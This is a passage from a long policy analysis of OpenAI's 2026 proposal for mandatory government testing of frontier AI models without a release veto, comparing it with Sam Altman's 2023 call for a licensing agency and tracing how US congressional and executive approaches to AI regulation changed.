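Altman opposed the government having the power to stop a release, but OpenAI's paper did propose regulation. If Congress enacted the whole paper, the company would be legally required to submit its best models for testing, hire auditors, report incidents and publish results, and it would face penalties if it failed to. The coverage can give the impression that Altman wanted the government to test AI models instead of regulating them. The Next Web described one request for resources and another for a particular kind of regulation "not to exist", which is fair only with respect to approvals.

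Lehane left some room for a required green light later, telling reporters that it was too early to discuss one because "you have to do these first steps" before working out the rest. OpenAI also wrote that CAISI should be able to take on new responsibilities as risks became clearer. Neither remark commits the company to accepting a veto later, and the paper's description of CAISI's role rules one out for now.

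The simple version describes the short term fairly well. OpenAI wanted Congress to build up CAISI first and require evaluations only afterwards. If Congress had followed that order in the summer of 2026, the first visible results would have been a bigger budget and more scientists, while testing remained voluntary. Someone who heard only the opening request could easily have mistaken it for the whole proposal.

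### What if a model is too dangerous?

The paper's largest gap is that OpenAI did not say what should happen if CAISI finishes on time and concludes that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus and that its safeguards are easy to get around. The journalist Shakeel Hashim pointed out this omission in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Hashim noted that the same question arises if a company finds such a danger in its own tests.

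Read literally, the paper would let the company release the model as long as it published CAISI's findings and its own response. Doing so would be embarrassing, and the company might face lawsuits if someone were harmed. It might also break its separate duty to apply "appropriate safeguards", which could bring a penalty. But OpenAI did not say who would judge which safeguards are appropriate, or whether that judgment could come before the release.

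Khan thought publicity and liability would work well enough for most risks. They are weakest against catastrophes, because a court case after an epidemic cannot undo it. She was more critical of the deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to keep up, companies would release models before testing was complete, so the rule would be least effective when the regulator was most overloaded. She suggested a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She did value that OpenAI's design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public.

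Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expected the problem to resolve itself in extreme cases, because if a test result were alarming enough, the president and the security agencies would act whether or not the law authorised them to, and the companies would go along. He may well be right, but officials would then be improvising a veto with no published criteria or deadline, which is close to the uncertainty that Lehane had complained about in Trump's order. An improvised veto would also be of little use when a result was worrying but not extreme.

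In July, Lehane (2026) restated the essentials of the plan in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He wrote that CAISI could move frontier safety towards "preventing harm before it occurs" and away from relying mainly on accountability afterwards. Under the June proposal, though, CAISI could prevent harm only if the developer took its advice. Most developers probably would most of the time, since they would have to explain a refusal in public.

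### Reactions to the paper

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy in 2025, thought the plan seemed reasonable. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, he wrote that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency was the way to make sure that testing "does not become a licensing regime". He feared that the secrecy in Trump's order could turn voluntary tests into a permit system that nobody had voted for. This could happen because a company that does not know the criteria cannot tell whether its model is acceptable, so it may wait until officials indicate that they are satisfied. But a civilian tester is not enough to prevent this, since the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before they are sold, is also a civilian agency. Public criteria and OpenAI's deadline would probably help more.

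Mowshowitz, who worries much more than Ball about catastrophic risks, also liked the paper. He called it "highly reasonable" and better than he had expected, and said he would seriously consider a law along similar lines. His main concerns were that Congress would further dilute the state laws, which were already compromises, and that an administration might then enforce the result selectively or not at all. He also thought that fines of a million dollars would achieve nothing. The size of these companies supports his view, since investors had just valued Anthropic at $965 billion, nearly a million times such a fine.

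He worried about preemption because it would be hard to reverse. If Congress barred the states from acting on any frontier risk and then never returned to the subject, the country would have given up state law as a route to stronger rules in exchange for a modest federal law. He preferred that the federal law displace only the state provisions it duplicated, such as those on audits and published safety frameworks. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also liked a lot of the paper but was extremely wary of preemption.

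Khan reached a similar conclusion by looking at the order in which the plan's parts would have to take effect. OpenAI presented its plan as a list of obligations, she wrote, but many of them depend on things that do not exist yet, including agreed tests, definitions and qualified assessors. Congress can override state laws in a day, while the new system would take years to build. If Congress overrode the state laws before the new system was ready, they would be gone without a working replacement.

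OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", which could mean either that the law has passed or that the system is running. Congress could remove much of the danger of a gap between state and federal rules by copying the definitions and penalties in California's SB 53, which are already in force, into the federal law from the start. The gap would then affect only the new parts, especially the measurement of self-improvement.

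Lawmakers had little time to consider any of this before the November elections. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, who was also due to meet Altman, answered "It's June" when Semafor asked her whether Congress could pass an AI law that year.

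## How does a licence differ from a mandatory test without a veto?

Under both proposals, the most capable models would be tested before release. If a model did badly, a licensing agency could stop its release, whereas OpenAI's plan of June 2026 would leave the decision to the model's developer.

The 2023 column below combines what Altman wrote to the senators that June with his Senate Judiciary Committee testimony. Where these conflict, the table uses what he told Kennedy, which was his fullest answer. The other column covers only OpenAI's June 2026 paper. It leaves out the company's September request to Congress for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

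| Feature | Altman, 2023 | OpenAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models above a capability threshold (a compute threshold would be easier but less accurate) | The most capable frontier models; policymakers would set the thresholds |
| Smaller developers | Lighter rules below the threshold | Outside the testing requirement |
| Dangers named | Biological agents, persuasion, a model that copies itself and escapes | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; AI that speeds up AI development |
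| Who tests | Unclear; he mentioned the company, the agency and outside experts | CAISI, once it has the capacity, as well as the developer |
| Pass mark | Yes, but he gave no figures | None |
| Who decides on release | Silent; by implication, the licensing agency | The developer |
| Missed deadline | Silent; he proposed no deadline | The developer may release the model without penalty |
| Can the government revoke permission? | Yes | No, because the developer needs no permission |
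| What the public sees | The developer's test results | CAISI's findings, the developer's response, and its safety framework and reports |
| Outside auditors | Judge whether a model meets the safety standards | Check each large developer's compliance every year |
| The states | Silent | Congress would preempt their laws on the same risks |

After the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal praised Altman to reporters for his willingness to "commit to specific action". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, which quotes the remark, said the licensing proposal was not "ready for prime time". The gaps in the table support that judgment. For example, no one can say how strict the licence would have been without knowing what happens when the agency runs late.

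### What stayed and what went

Four parts of the 2023 proposal survived: the capability threshold, the tests before release, the independent audits and the lighter treatment of smaller developers. Two changed in substance.

The threshold now depends on a different list of dangers. OpenAI's 2026 list of severe risks leaves out persuasion, which was Altman's first example for Ossoff in 2023. Khan noted that it also omits privacy, discrimination and fraud, and she considered this narrowing the most consequential choice in the paper. She thought it was defensible, because catastrophes come from the risks that remain, but also convenient for OpenAI, because the government would do much of the work on those risks.

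The proposed audits also changed. The experts Altman described to Kennedy would have judged the model itself, down to "percentages of performance on question X or Y", whereas auditors under the 2026 plan would examine the company. A company could therefore release a model that did badly in CAISI's tests and still pass its audit that year, as long as its framework allowed the release.

Khan compared the audits and tests to a tollbooth for start-ups trying to develop frontier models. How much they would deter newcomers depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for the tests, and OpenAI specified neither. A licence would create the same expense, and the start-up would also need the agency's approval.

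OpenAI dropped the pass mark, the veto, the power to revoke permission and the new licensing agency. A pass mark sets in advance which test results are unacceptable. Suppose CAISI finds that a model raises a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure from 5% to 30%. Without a pass mark, the company can call 30% acceptable and CAISI can only disagree. The power to revoke goes further than a veto because it still applies after release and also puts the company's other frontier work at risk.

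OpenAI's 2026 plan is weaker than a licence in some respects, but its testing could be stricter. The plan requires government scientists to test the model themselves. If Congress had based the licence on Altman's milder written answers of June 2023, companies might have assessed their own models and sent in the paperwork.

### A dangerous model under each scheme

Suppose a company trains a model well above the threshold and submits it to the government on 1 March. The testers have 30 days. On 18 March they find that the model gives substantial help with a biological weapon, because it can spot a beginner's mistakes and explain how to correct them. To fill the gaps in the 2023 proposal, assume that the licensing agency runs the test, has the same 30 days and holds the veto.

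The schemes would already have differed before March, because only the licensed company would have needed permission to start training.

On 18 March, the agency tells the licensed company that its model has failed and cannot be released. The company can try to fix the model and resubmit it, or challenge the result in court, as American companies can with most licensing decisions. It is less clear what would count as a fix. Altman told Ossoff that there should be "limits on what a deployed model is capable of", which suggests that the dangerous knowledge must be removed from the model. But some of the targets that OpenAI set for its own models at the time measured how often they refused harmful requests. A model that has the knowledge to make a weapon but almost always refuses to help would fail a test of capability and might pass a test of refusals.

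OpenAI's 2026 plan is clearer on this point, because CAISI would assess the model together with its safeguards. On 18 March, CAISI might recommend strengthening the filter on biology questions, or limiting access to the model's advanced biology capabilities to laboratories that the company has checked. The company can follow the recommendation fully, follow part of it, or release the model unchanged.

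Whichever the company chooses, it has to publish the finding and its response. But if it announces that a model is good at helping with biological weapons, would-be attackers learn which model to use. OpenAI would allow companies to redact their own safety reports, but it did not mention redactions to CAISI's findings. Congress would presumably allow some. Altman raised the general issue in 2023, when he wrote that any disclosure regime must "prioritize the security of the information disclosed".

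The deadline on 31 March changes nothing under either scheme, because the testers have finished. The licensed company still isn't allowed to release its model, while the other company has been free to release its model since 18 March. If that company has spent the time adding safeguards, it may want CAISI to test the new version, but OpenAI did not say whether a second test would start a new 30-day period.

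Suppose next that both companies release their models in April, and in June the police discover that someone has used one of them in an attempted attack. The licensed company must have passed a second test before release, so the agency's tests missed something. The agency can revoke the licence, but that would also affect the company's other models, and officials might hesitate if hospitals and banks rely on them. Marcus had wanted an agency that could recall a single product, but Altman did not propose one. Still, the threat of losing the licence would probably make the company withdraw the model.

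Under OpenAI's plan, the company has to report the incident, and it faces penalties if it has broken any of its safety duties. Victims can sue. CAISI cannot order the company to take the model offline, so the company would again decide whether to do so, although a court might order it to. If the company had let people download the weights, neither an agency nor a court could get all the copies back.

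CAISI's report would matter a great deal in a lawsuit. Altman wrote to Durbin in 2023 that liability rules should consider whether a developer had built "reasonable safeguards" and whether the user had worked around them. A company that had ignored a written warning from CAISI would struggle to show that its safeguards were reasonable. A licensed company could tell the court that the government had tested its model and passed it. A veto can therefore weaken the lawsuits that would otherwise discourage carelessness, unless Congress provides that a licence is no defence.

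### The same model with too few testers

Now suppose several of the government's biologists have left for better-paid jobs, and by 31 March nobody has started the biological tests. The model is just as dangerous, but the government doesn't know it.

Under OpenAI's plan, the company may release the model on 1 April without penalty. It must still do its own assessment, which may have found the danger. But the government has made no finding for the company to publish or answer, and a victim has no official warning to show a court. Khan wrote that the test "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", and the publicity and much of the legal pressure also depend on that capacity.

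The only sanction that might take effect is the proposed ban on government use of unevaluated models. Oddly, it would bar this model from federal computers but not the model in the first version of the case, which CAISI had evaluated and found dangerous.

The result under a licence depends on what happens when the agency misses its deadline, which Altman never described. If the company still needs the agency's approval, the model has to wait, perhaps until July. This protects the public, but it also delays safe models, and the companies will complain to Congress. If the company gets its licence automatically when the deadline passes, it releases the model on 1 April, as it would under OpenAI's plan.

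A licence granted automatically does little to restrain a company at release. Its remaining advantage is that the agency could finish the test in May, discover the danger and revoke the licence. OpenAI did not say whether CAISI would continue a late evaluation after the model was out. Even if it did, CAISI could only recommend changes. Blumenthal's warning about agencies that lack scientists applies to both schemes.

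### How advice becomes approval

In practice, most companies would find it hard to ignore the government's scientists, even though the law would let them, so a test without a veto could gradually come to work like a requirement for approval.

Part of the pressure would come from customers. A hospital choosing between two models would have to justify buying the one CAISI had criticised, and its insurer might object. The AI company's lawyers would know how a rejected recommendation would look in court, so they might advise following even one that the engineers thought was wrong. Because OpenAI left the standard for liability undefined, a company's safest course would be to do what CAISI suggests.

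Government purchasing could work in the same way. Strictly, OpenAI's proposed ban would only push companies to take the test. But agencies could also consider the results when choosing between suppliers, so a company that wanted a large defence contract would have a reason to do well on the test.

Official pressure is probably the strongest of these forces, since the government has power over AI companies in many other areas, including chip exports and antitrust. Mowshowitz expected companies to cooperate if a test result was alarming enough, whatever the law said. He thought even the tests under Trump's executive order were not entirely voluntary. The government delayed some releases later in 2026.

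Pressure of this kind can build up without anyone deciding to create a licence. CAISI might ask a company for two more weeks after the deadline. The company would have the right to refuse, but it would wait because it plans to bring a new model to the same officials in three months and wants a fair hearing. Its competitors would hear about this and wait when their turn came. After a year or two, no large company would release a model until CAISI said it was satisfied, although CAISI's role would still be advisory by law.

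How much pressure a recommendation puts on a company depends partly on whom the testers answer to. In November 2026, officials at the testing office, by then renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The arrangement raised concerns about the testing office's independence. A company can treat a recommendation from a Commerce Department scientist as technical advice, but if it suspects that the White House is behind the recommendation, it also has to consider what else the White House could do to it.

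An informal veto would lack some protections that a formal one usually has. A company that is refused a licence can ask for the reasons and go to court. If it only follows advice, a court generally has no decision to review. Khan made a similar point about rule changes. Federal agencies normally must invite public comment and give reasons before revising binding requirements, and OpenAI's paper did not describe such a process for CAISI.

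The pressure would also vary by company. It would be strong for a large developer with government contracts, a reputation and plenty of money to lose. A company close to bankruptcy might release a dangerous model to save itself, because it could not pay damages and might not exist by the time of the trial. Only a veto would give the government a clear legal power to stop the release.

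## When did Altman turn against approvals, and what reasons did he give?

Altman gave up on the licensing agency sometime between 22 June 2023, when he still supported licences in his written answers, and 11 April 2025, when an interviewer asked whether he still believed in the agency and he said it wasn't "quite the right policy proposal". He gave many interviews in those 22 months, and one of them may date the change more closely. Four weeks after the April interview, the chairman of a Senate committee asked him about a European-style approval process, and he said it would be "disastrous".

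### From licences to voluntary testing

In those written answers, Altman treated voluntary commitments as a stopgap until Congress passed laws. A month later, the White House obtained such commitments from OpenAI and other leading developers. By early 2025, OpenAI was proposing voluntary cooperation in place of binding rules.

On 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047, a bill he had introduced. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed the letter, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's position than of Altman's. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to write and follow safety protocols, which the state's attorney general would enforce. It would not have required state approval before a release, so OpenAI could oppose the bill without opposing approvals.

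Kwon mainly argued that the federal government, rather than California, should regulate frontier models. He wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that federal agencies had "the resources and knowledge" to manage them. He argued that those agencies would have fewer experts if states competed for the few available. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He said states could still legislate on narrower matters, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

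Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because most of Kwon's objections would apply to any state law on frontier safety. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

Kwon also wrote that OpenAI supported federal regulation, as Altman had in his 2023 testimony. But the bills in Congress that he listed would give legal backing to the AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and support AI education, and none would introduce licensing. He didn't mention the licensing agency that Altman had asked for 15 months earlier, although a federal licence was an obvious alternative to a state law. The omission suggests that OpenAI had stopped pressing for licences by then, but it doesn't show that anyone there had decided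 against them.

OpenAI's next federal plan was much looser. In March 2025, after President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's order on AI, the White House was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan. In OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025) proposed that companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would oversee the partnership, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Participating companies would get classified information about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from some liability, including relief from state laws on frontier safety. By Lehane's count, state legislators had introduced 781 AI bills since January.

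He described the same bargain in an interview published in Insurance Journal (2025), saying the government could give companies liability protections if they voluntarily worked with the institute to review their models.

Altman's 2023 proposal would have barred a company from releasing a model that failed the tests. Lehane's proposal, in early 2025, would have let companies skip the tests and lose only some benefits. By June 2026, OpenAI wanted compulsory tests for the most capable models and opposed blanket safe harbours, which brought it part of the way back towards licensing.

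### "I have learned more about how the government works"

Altman's own change of mind is on record from a month after that submission, when Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conference, interviewed him on stage in Vancouver. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Anderson recalled that Altman had asked the Senate for a safety agency with the power to refuse licences, and asked whether he still believed in it.

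"I have learned more about how the government works," Altman said. "I don't think this is quite the right policy proposal."

When Anderson asked what the right proposal was, Altman said very advanced models needed external safety testing, so that people would know when a model was getting close to "danger zones". He thought "maybe the companies themselves" would come up with the framework. He added that society should decide which threats to focus on most, define rigorous tests for them, and have a system that lets everyone understand what companies are releasing.

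Altman addressed the reversal directly, but in only two sentences, and he did not say what he had learned. He may have meant that agencies are slow, that they can't hire enough experts, that industry captures them, or that a new president can redirect them. These problems call for different remedies. Congress can address a lack of expertise by paying for more scientists, which Altman asked for in June 2026, but letting the companies design the framework would make industry capture worse.

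His answer at TED already made the main distinction in OpenAI's 2026 paper. He no longer wanted an agency that could refuse permission, but he still wanted outsiders to test the strongest models. He did not say whether the tests should be compulsory.

### The Senate hearing of 8 May 2025

Altman next appeared before Congress at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on competition with China (official record: Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). He testified alongside Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data centre company CoreWeave and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

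Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, opened by asking whether America would choose entrepreneurial freedom or "the command and control policies of Europe". Altman set aside his script and said Cruz had inspired him. He told a story about learning to program in his attic in St. Louis and added, "I do not want to live in Europe either."

In his questions, Cruz returned to the subject of Europe. He said that "standards" was often a code word for regulations, that such rules had killed Europe's technology industry, and that California's SB 1047 would have created something like a department of motor vehicles for AI models. He then asked how harmful it would be to the race if America followed the EU and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI".

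"I think that would be disastrous," Altman said.

The question was very leading. Few witnesses would tell a committee chairman that they favoured a heavy-handed process, and Altman may have been objecting more to the heavy-handedness than to the approval itself. As with Senator Graham in 2023, he gave a short, emphatic answer that matched the senator's views.

Little of the explanation he then gave was about approvals. He said that AI depends on computing infrastructure, algorithms and data, and that a country that lacks any one of them can't make the best models. He said uncompetitive rules about training data would hurt, as would failing to build data centres or make chips. He came closest to discussing approvals when he said that if American companies were prevented from building the products people want, people would use someone else's.

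Su and Intrator did not object, and Smith was more specific than Altman had been. He warned against "preapproval requirements", including at the state level, because they would slow innovation. But near the end of the hearing, Smith said the federal government should lead on "pre-release reviews", so he too distinguished between reviewing a model and requiring approval for its release.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, spoke next. He said he did not think anyone, even on his own side, was proposing European-style preapproval, and he asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no. He thought some policy was good but could easily go too far, and he had become more afraid of that "as I have learned more about how the world works." He had told Anderson almost exactly the same thing, but about the government instead of the world. His answer to Schatz is better evidence than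 the "disastrous" remark, because Schatz had given him an easy opportunity to ask for stronger rules.

Altman then said that people who board an aeroplane want to trust that it is safe without testing it themselves. Passengers can trust an aeroplane partly because the Federal Aviation Administration must certify its design before an airline can fly it, so the example supports approvals better than it supports his answer. In June 2023, Altman himself had mentioned air travel as an industry where licences were normal.

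He was also the least enthusiastic of the four witnesses about official standards. Senator Maria Cantwell asked each for a yes or no on whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the AI Safety Institute, to set AI standards. The other three said yes, but Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He told Cruz that he was nervous about anyone setting standards too early, but was happy for the government to adopt them once the industry had worked them out. In 2023, he had wanted a broad range of experts to write the standards.

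Altman still supported outside testing. When Senator John Hickenlooper asked about independent evaluations "done voluntarily", Altman called external testers "a critical part" of OpenAI's process because they found things its own staff had missed. In written answers after the hearing, he told Cantwell that OpenAI's work with the AI Safety Institute was a good model for a voluntary partnership. Schatz asked in writing whether OpenAI still maintained the voluntary commitments it had made under President Biden. Altman replied that the company "continues to prioritize" safe and transparent AI, but didn't say whether it still maintained those commitments. When Schatz asked the same question about separate commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul, Altman said that OpenAI remained committed to them.

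No senator asked Altman about the agency he had proposed two years earlier. *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) called the hearing a notable shift in posture for him and other industry leaders. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, put Altman's 2023 remarks beside his new statement and asked, "What changed?" Mowshowitz, who quoted Wildeford in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Wildeford's summary left out the words "heavy handed" and the comparison with the EU, which makes Altman's statement sound broader than it was. But the exchange with Anderson, in which nobody described the agency in pejorative terms, supports the broader reading.

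### A different picture of the danger

By April 2026, Altman was describing the safety problem itself differently. At an online event about a policy document on superintelligence that OpenAI had released that morning, he said that extremely capable models were "very close now" (transcript in OpenAI, *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI*, 2026).

Altman said early thinking about AI safety assumed there would be very few AIs, so making sure those few behaved well would be enough. He now expected a great many, including open-source models that would soon be good at finding security flaws. Even if every leading company prevented misuse of its own models, someone could misuse an open-source one. He gave the example of a power plant running software that nobody has understood for 20 years and nobody can patch. Companies could give new models to trusted defenders first, but many other organisations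 would have to do the repairs.

He expected something similar in biology. He said somebody would eventually use a model to develop a pathogen, so the world needed ways to detect outbreaks and treat people quickly. He added that developers still had to make their own systems safe. As long as the careful companies stayed at the frontier, their precautions would give everyone else a "time advantage".

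Altman did not conclude in his remarks on resilience that this was a reason to give up on licences. It could be one, because an agency that controls five companies does not control a model that anyone can download. But if the leading companies' precautions give defenders time, a government that could hold back a dangerous model might give them more.

### Which of his reasons were new?

Altman had already raised competition with China in 2023, when he told Senator Welch that an agency might slow American companies so much that China would pull ahead. He still asked for an agency. Two years later, when Cruz asked how far ahead America was, Altman said "not a huge amount of time" and listed sensible regulation among the things that would keep it ahead.

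OpenAI and Altman did not quite agree on how worrying China's progress was. In March 2025, Lehane told the White House that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek showed America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". When Cruz asked Altman in May how big a deal DeepSeek was, he said, "Not a huge deal." Altman was talking about one company's model and app, so he could still have thought the overall lead was shrinking. But his answer was strangely relaxed for someone who thought a regulatory delay could cost America the race.

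His idea of how America could influence other countries changed more. In 2023, he thought the United States could write standards that others would have to adopt. In 2025, he told senators that American influence comes from people around the world choosing American products, as they do with iPhones and Google. A licensing agency would help the United States set standards, but any delay it caused to American products would reduce the influence that comes from them.

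Altman gave an example of such a delay when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe. He said OpenAI had an in-joke about announcing a great new feature that was "not available in the EU", because the long process before a model could be released there left users months behind. This shows that regulation can delay a release, but it isn't an example of the approval process Cruz had described. The EU's AI Act does not require a government to approve general-purpose models before release, and its main duties for their developers did not apply until August 2025. Senator Cynthia Lummis blamed Europe's privacy law instead.

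Iterative deployment was also an old argument. Altman had made it to Senator Coons in 2023, when it fitted well with his licensing proposal, under which companies would release weak models freely and learn from them but need permission to release strong ones. He repeated it at TED, saying that OpenAI learned to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Anderson objected that a good record with weaker models does not settle what will happen with much stronger ones, and said that people wanted to know that someone could shut things down quickly. Altman agreed that the stakes would rise. The argument is much harder to use against approvals for strong models, because the stakes of releasing those are no longer low.

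The burden of conflicting rules does seem to be a new concern. Altman did not raise it with the senators in 2023, when hardly any state had tried to regulate frontier models. In 2025, he told Lummis that a patchwork of state laws would be "quite bad", that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of regulation, and that he wanted one federal framework with a light touch. But a federal licence that overrode state laws would also have given OpenAI one set of rules to follow, so the patchwork can't explain why he dropped the licence.

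The government's lack of expertise is the hardest reason to trace. Blumenthal raised it in 2023, but Altman did not take it up. In 2024, Kwon wrote that the federal agencies already had the knowledge they needed. By June 2026, OpenAI wanted Congress to delay compulsory testing until CAISI had enough technical expertise. Altman's remark that "I have learned more about how the government works" may have been his first hint of this concern, but it could have meant something else. Kwon was trying to keep California from regulating AI, so he had reason to flatter the federal agencies. His letter also covered managing national security crises, which takes different skills from testing a model. Even so, OpenAI's description of the government's abilities changed along with what it asked the government to do.

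None of these reasons implies that the dangers had shrunk. At TED, Altman still listed bioterrorism, cyberattacks and self-improving models that could lead to a loss of control as "big risks". These overlap heavily with the dangers he had named to the Senate in 2023. But his estimate of the harm that regulation could do had grown, as he told Schatz. The emphasis also changed in his prepared statement for the 2025 hearing, which mentions "new risk areas" in a sentence and says that the good from AI will outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude".

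The exception is persuasion, which in 2023 was Altman's first example of a capability that should require a licence. At TED, he put disinformation among the "other stuff" people often mean when they talk about AI risk. After the 2025 hearing, Senator Roger Wicker reminded him of his prediction that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, and asked whether the law should ban superhuman persuasion. Altman replied that OpenAI's models had robust guardrails and were designed not to have an agenda, but he did not say whether he wanted a ban.

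### Was the licence only for later systems?

One could argue that Altman never reversed himself, because the licence he proposed in 2023 was for systems that did not exist yet, as he told Hirono at the time. O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, quoted him on the risks of "increasingly powerful" AI, which also suggests he was looking ahead. Cruz, by contrast, asked about a process for AI in general, with no threshold. Someone could consistently think it disastrous to require approval for every chatbot and sensible to require it for a model that can design a virus.

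This defence works for the exchange with Cruz taken alone, but less well for the TED interview, where Anderson asked about the licensing agency itself. Altman could easily have said that the agency was a good idea but premature. Instead, he said that it wasn't the right proposal and suggested testing in its place.

His own forecasts are a bigger problem for the defence. In 2023, he thought AGI might take a long time, but in his prepared statement of 8 May 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident" of reaching it during Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029. The statement gave OpenAI's definition of AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Montgomery had warned in 2023 that a new regulator would take years to set up. If Altman still wanted an agency to license systems approaching AGI, and expected AGI within four years, he should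 have been asking Congress to start building that agency, but he asked for a light touch on the same day he submitted the forecast.

In his written answers of June 2023, he had also supported a lower threshold, with licences for models likely to be more capable than those already "shown to be safe". A model somewhat stronger than GPT-4 might have met that threshold even if it fell short of AGI, and OpenAI released several such models over the next three years.

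By June 2026, OpenAI itself was reporting early signs that AI was speeding up the development of better AI, which made it hard to argue that the relevant systems were still far away. Yet the company proposed only to monitor this, without a licence or the yearly limit on improvement that Altman and his co-founders had considered in 2023. Altman went to Washington that week to argue against any approval requirement, even for the strongest models.

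The remaining defence is Lehane's remark that it was too early to discuss mandatory approval because the government first had to build its testing capacity. On that view, OpenAI had postponed the question of approval without answering it. That position is coherent, but it differs from Altman's in 2023, when he told Kennedy that he would first create an agency with the power to withdraw licences.

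## How did Washington's approach to AI change between 2023 and 2026?

In 2023, senators of both parties wanted a federal agency to license advanced AI. By June 2026, Congress had passed no licensing law, and President Trump had just signed an executive order stating that it was not intended to create a licence. But only a few weeks earlier, officials had seriously discussed pre-release approval, after new models proved very good at hacking.

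### The interest in licensing in 2023

At Altman's hearing in May 2023, one Republican senator (Graham) and three Democrats (Durbin, Welch and Booker) supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Two days later, Welch and Senator Michael Bennet reintroduced a bill to create an independent regulator for digital platforms. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was also drafting AI legislation.

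The most detailed licensing plan came from Blumenthal and Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that had heard Altman. On 8 September 2023 they announced an outline for a law under which an independent oversight body would run a licensing regime, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Companies would need a licence to work on language models like GPT-4 or on "high risk" uses such as face recognition. To get one, they would have to test models for potential harm before deployment and disclose later failures, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). Hawley had told the May hearing that American agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, so his support suggests how popular licensing was that year.

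The framework went further than Altman, who had wanted licences only for later systems and not for GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling.

Without waiting for Congress, President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October that made one part of the July voluntary commitments compulsory. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) had to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials no power to stop a release.

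### Why no licensing law passed

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of 2023. Schumer held three closed briefings for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums" during the 2023–2024 Congress. Capitol Hill then paid little attention to AI until the spring of 2026, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

"I thought at that time that Congress was going to do something," Altman said of 2023 in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), published in September. He said it didn't because the pace of the technology made it hard to know how to "regulate the right things and not slow down innovation", and because it is generally hard to get Congress to do anything big.

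The Blumenthal–Hawley framework supports his first point. It used GPT-4 as its example of a model that should need a licence. Within about two years, anyone could download better models for free. A law that set the threshold at GPT-4's level would soon have applied to many ordinary products, and Congress would have had to amend it or let an agency change the threshold.

The framework also covered more than licensing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed its five pillars as licensing, legal accountability for harms, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. A company willing to accept licensing might still have opposed the provisions on lawsuits.

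Altman's account leaves out his own role. The licensing proposal needed continued support, and OpenAI seems to have stopped asking for a licence by August 2024. Senators had been impressed in 2023 to hear companies ask for regulation, but they were no longer hearing such requests. It is impossible to know whether steady pressure from the industry would have changed the outcome.

### Speed, China and the states in 2025

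Trump repealed many of Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to office on 20 January 2025 (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). He signed a second order that month aimed at removing regulatory barriers to American leadership in AI. In July, the administration followed with an "AI Action Plan" focused mainly on innovation, infrastructure and international competition. It reasoned that rules slow American companies down and that China benefits from the delay.

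The change of administration can better explain how bluntly Altman spoke against approvals in 2025 than why he lost interest in them. He disowned the licensing agency in April 2025, less than three months after the repeal, which fits the theory that he was adapting to a new government. But OpenAI had already gone quiet about licences while Biden was still president and his reporting rule was in force.

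With little federal regulation left, the debate in Washington moved to whether states could regulate AI themselves. Supporters of preemption put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the summer 2025 budget package and later offered to shorten it to five years. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict AI models or automated decision systems, with almost no federal rules to replace them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called it "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

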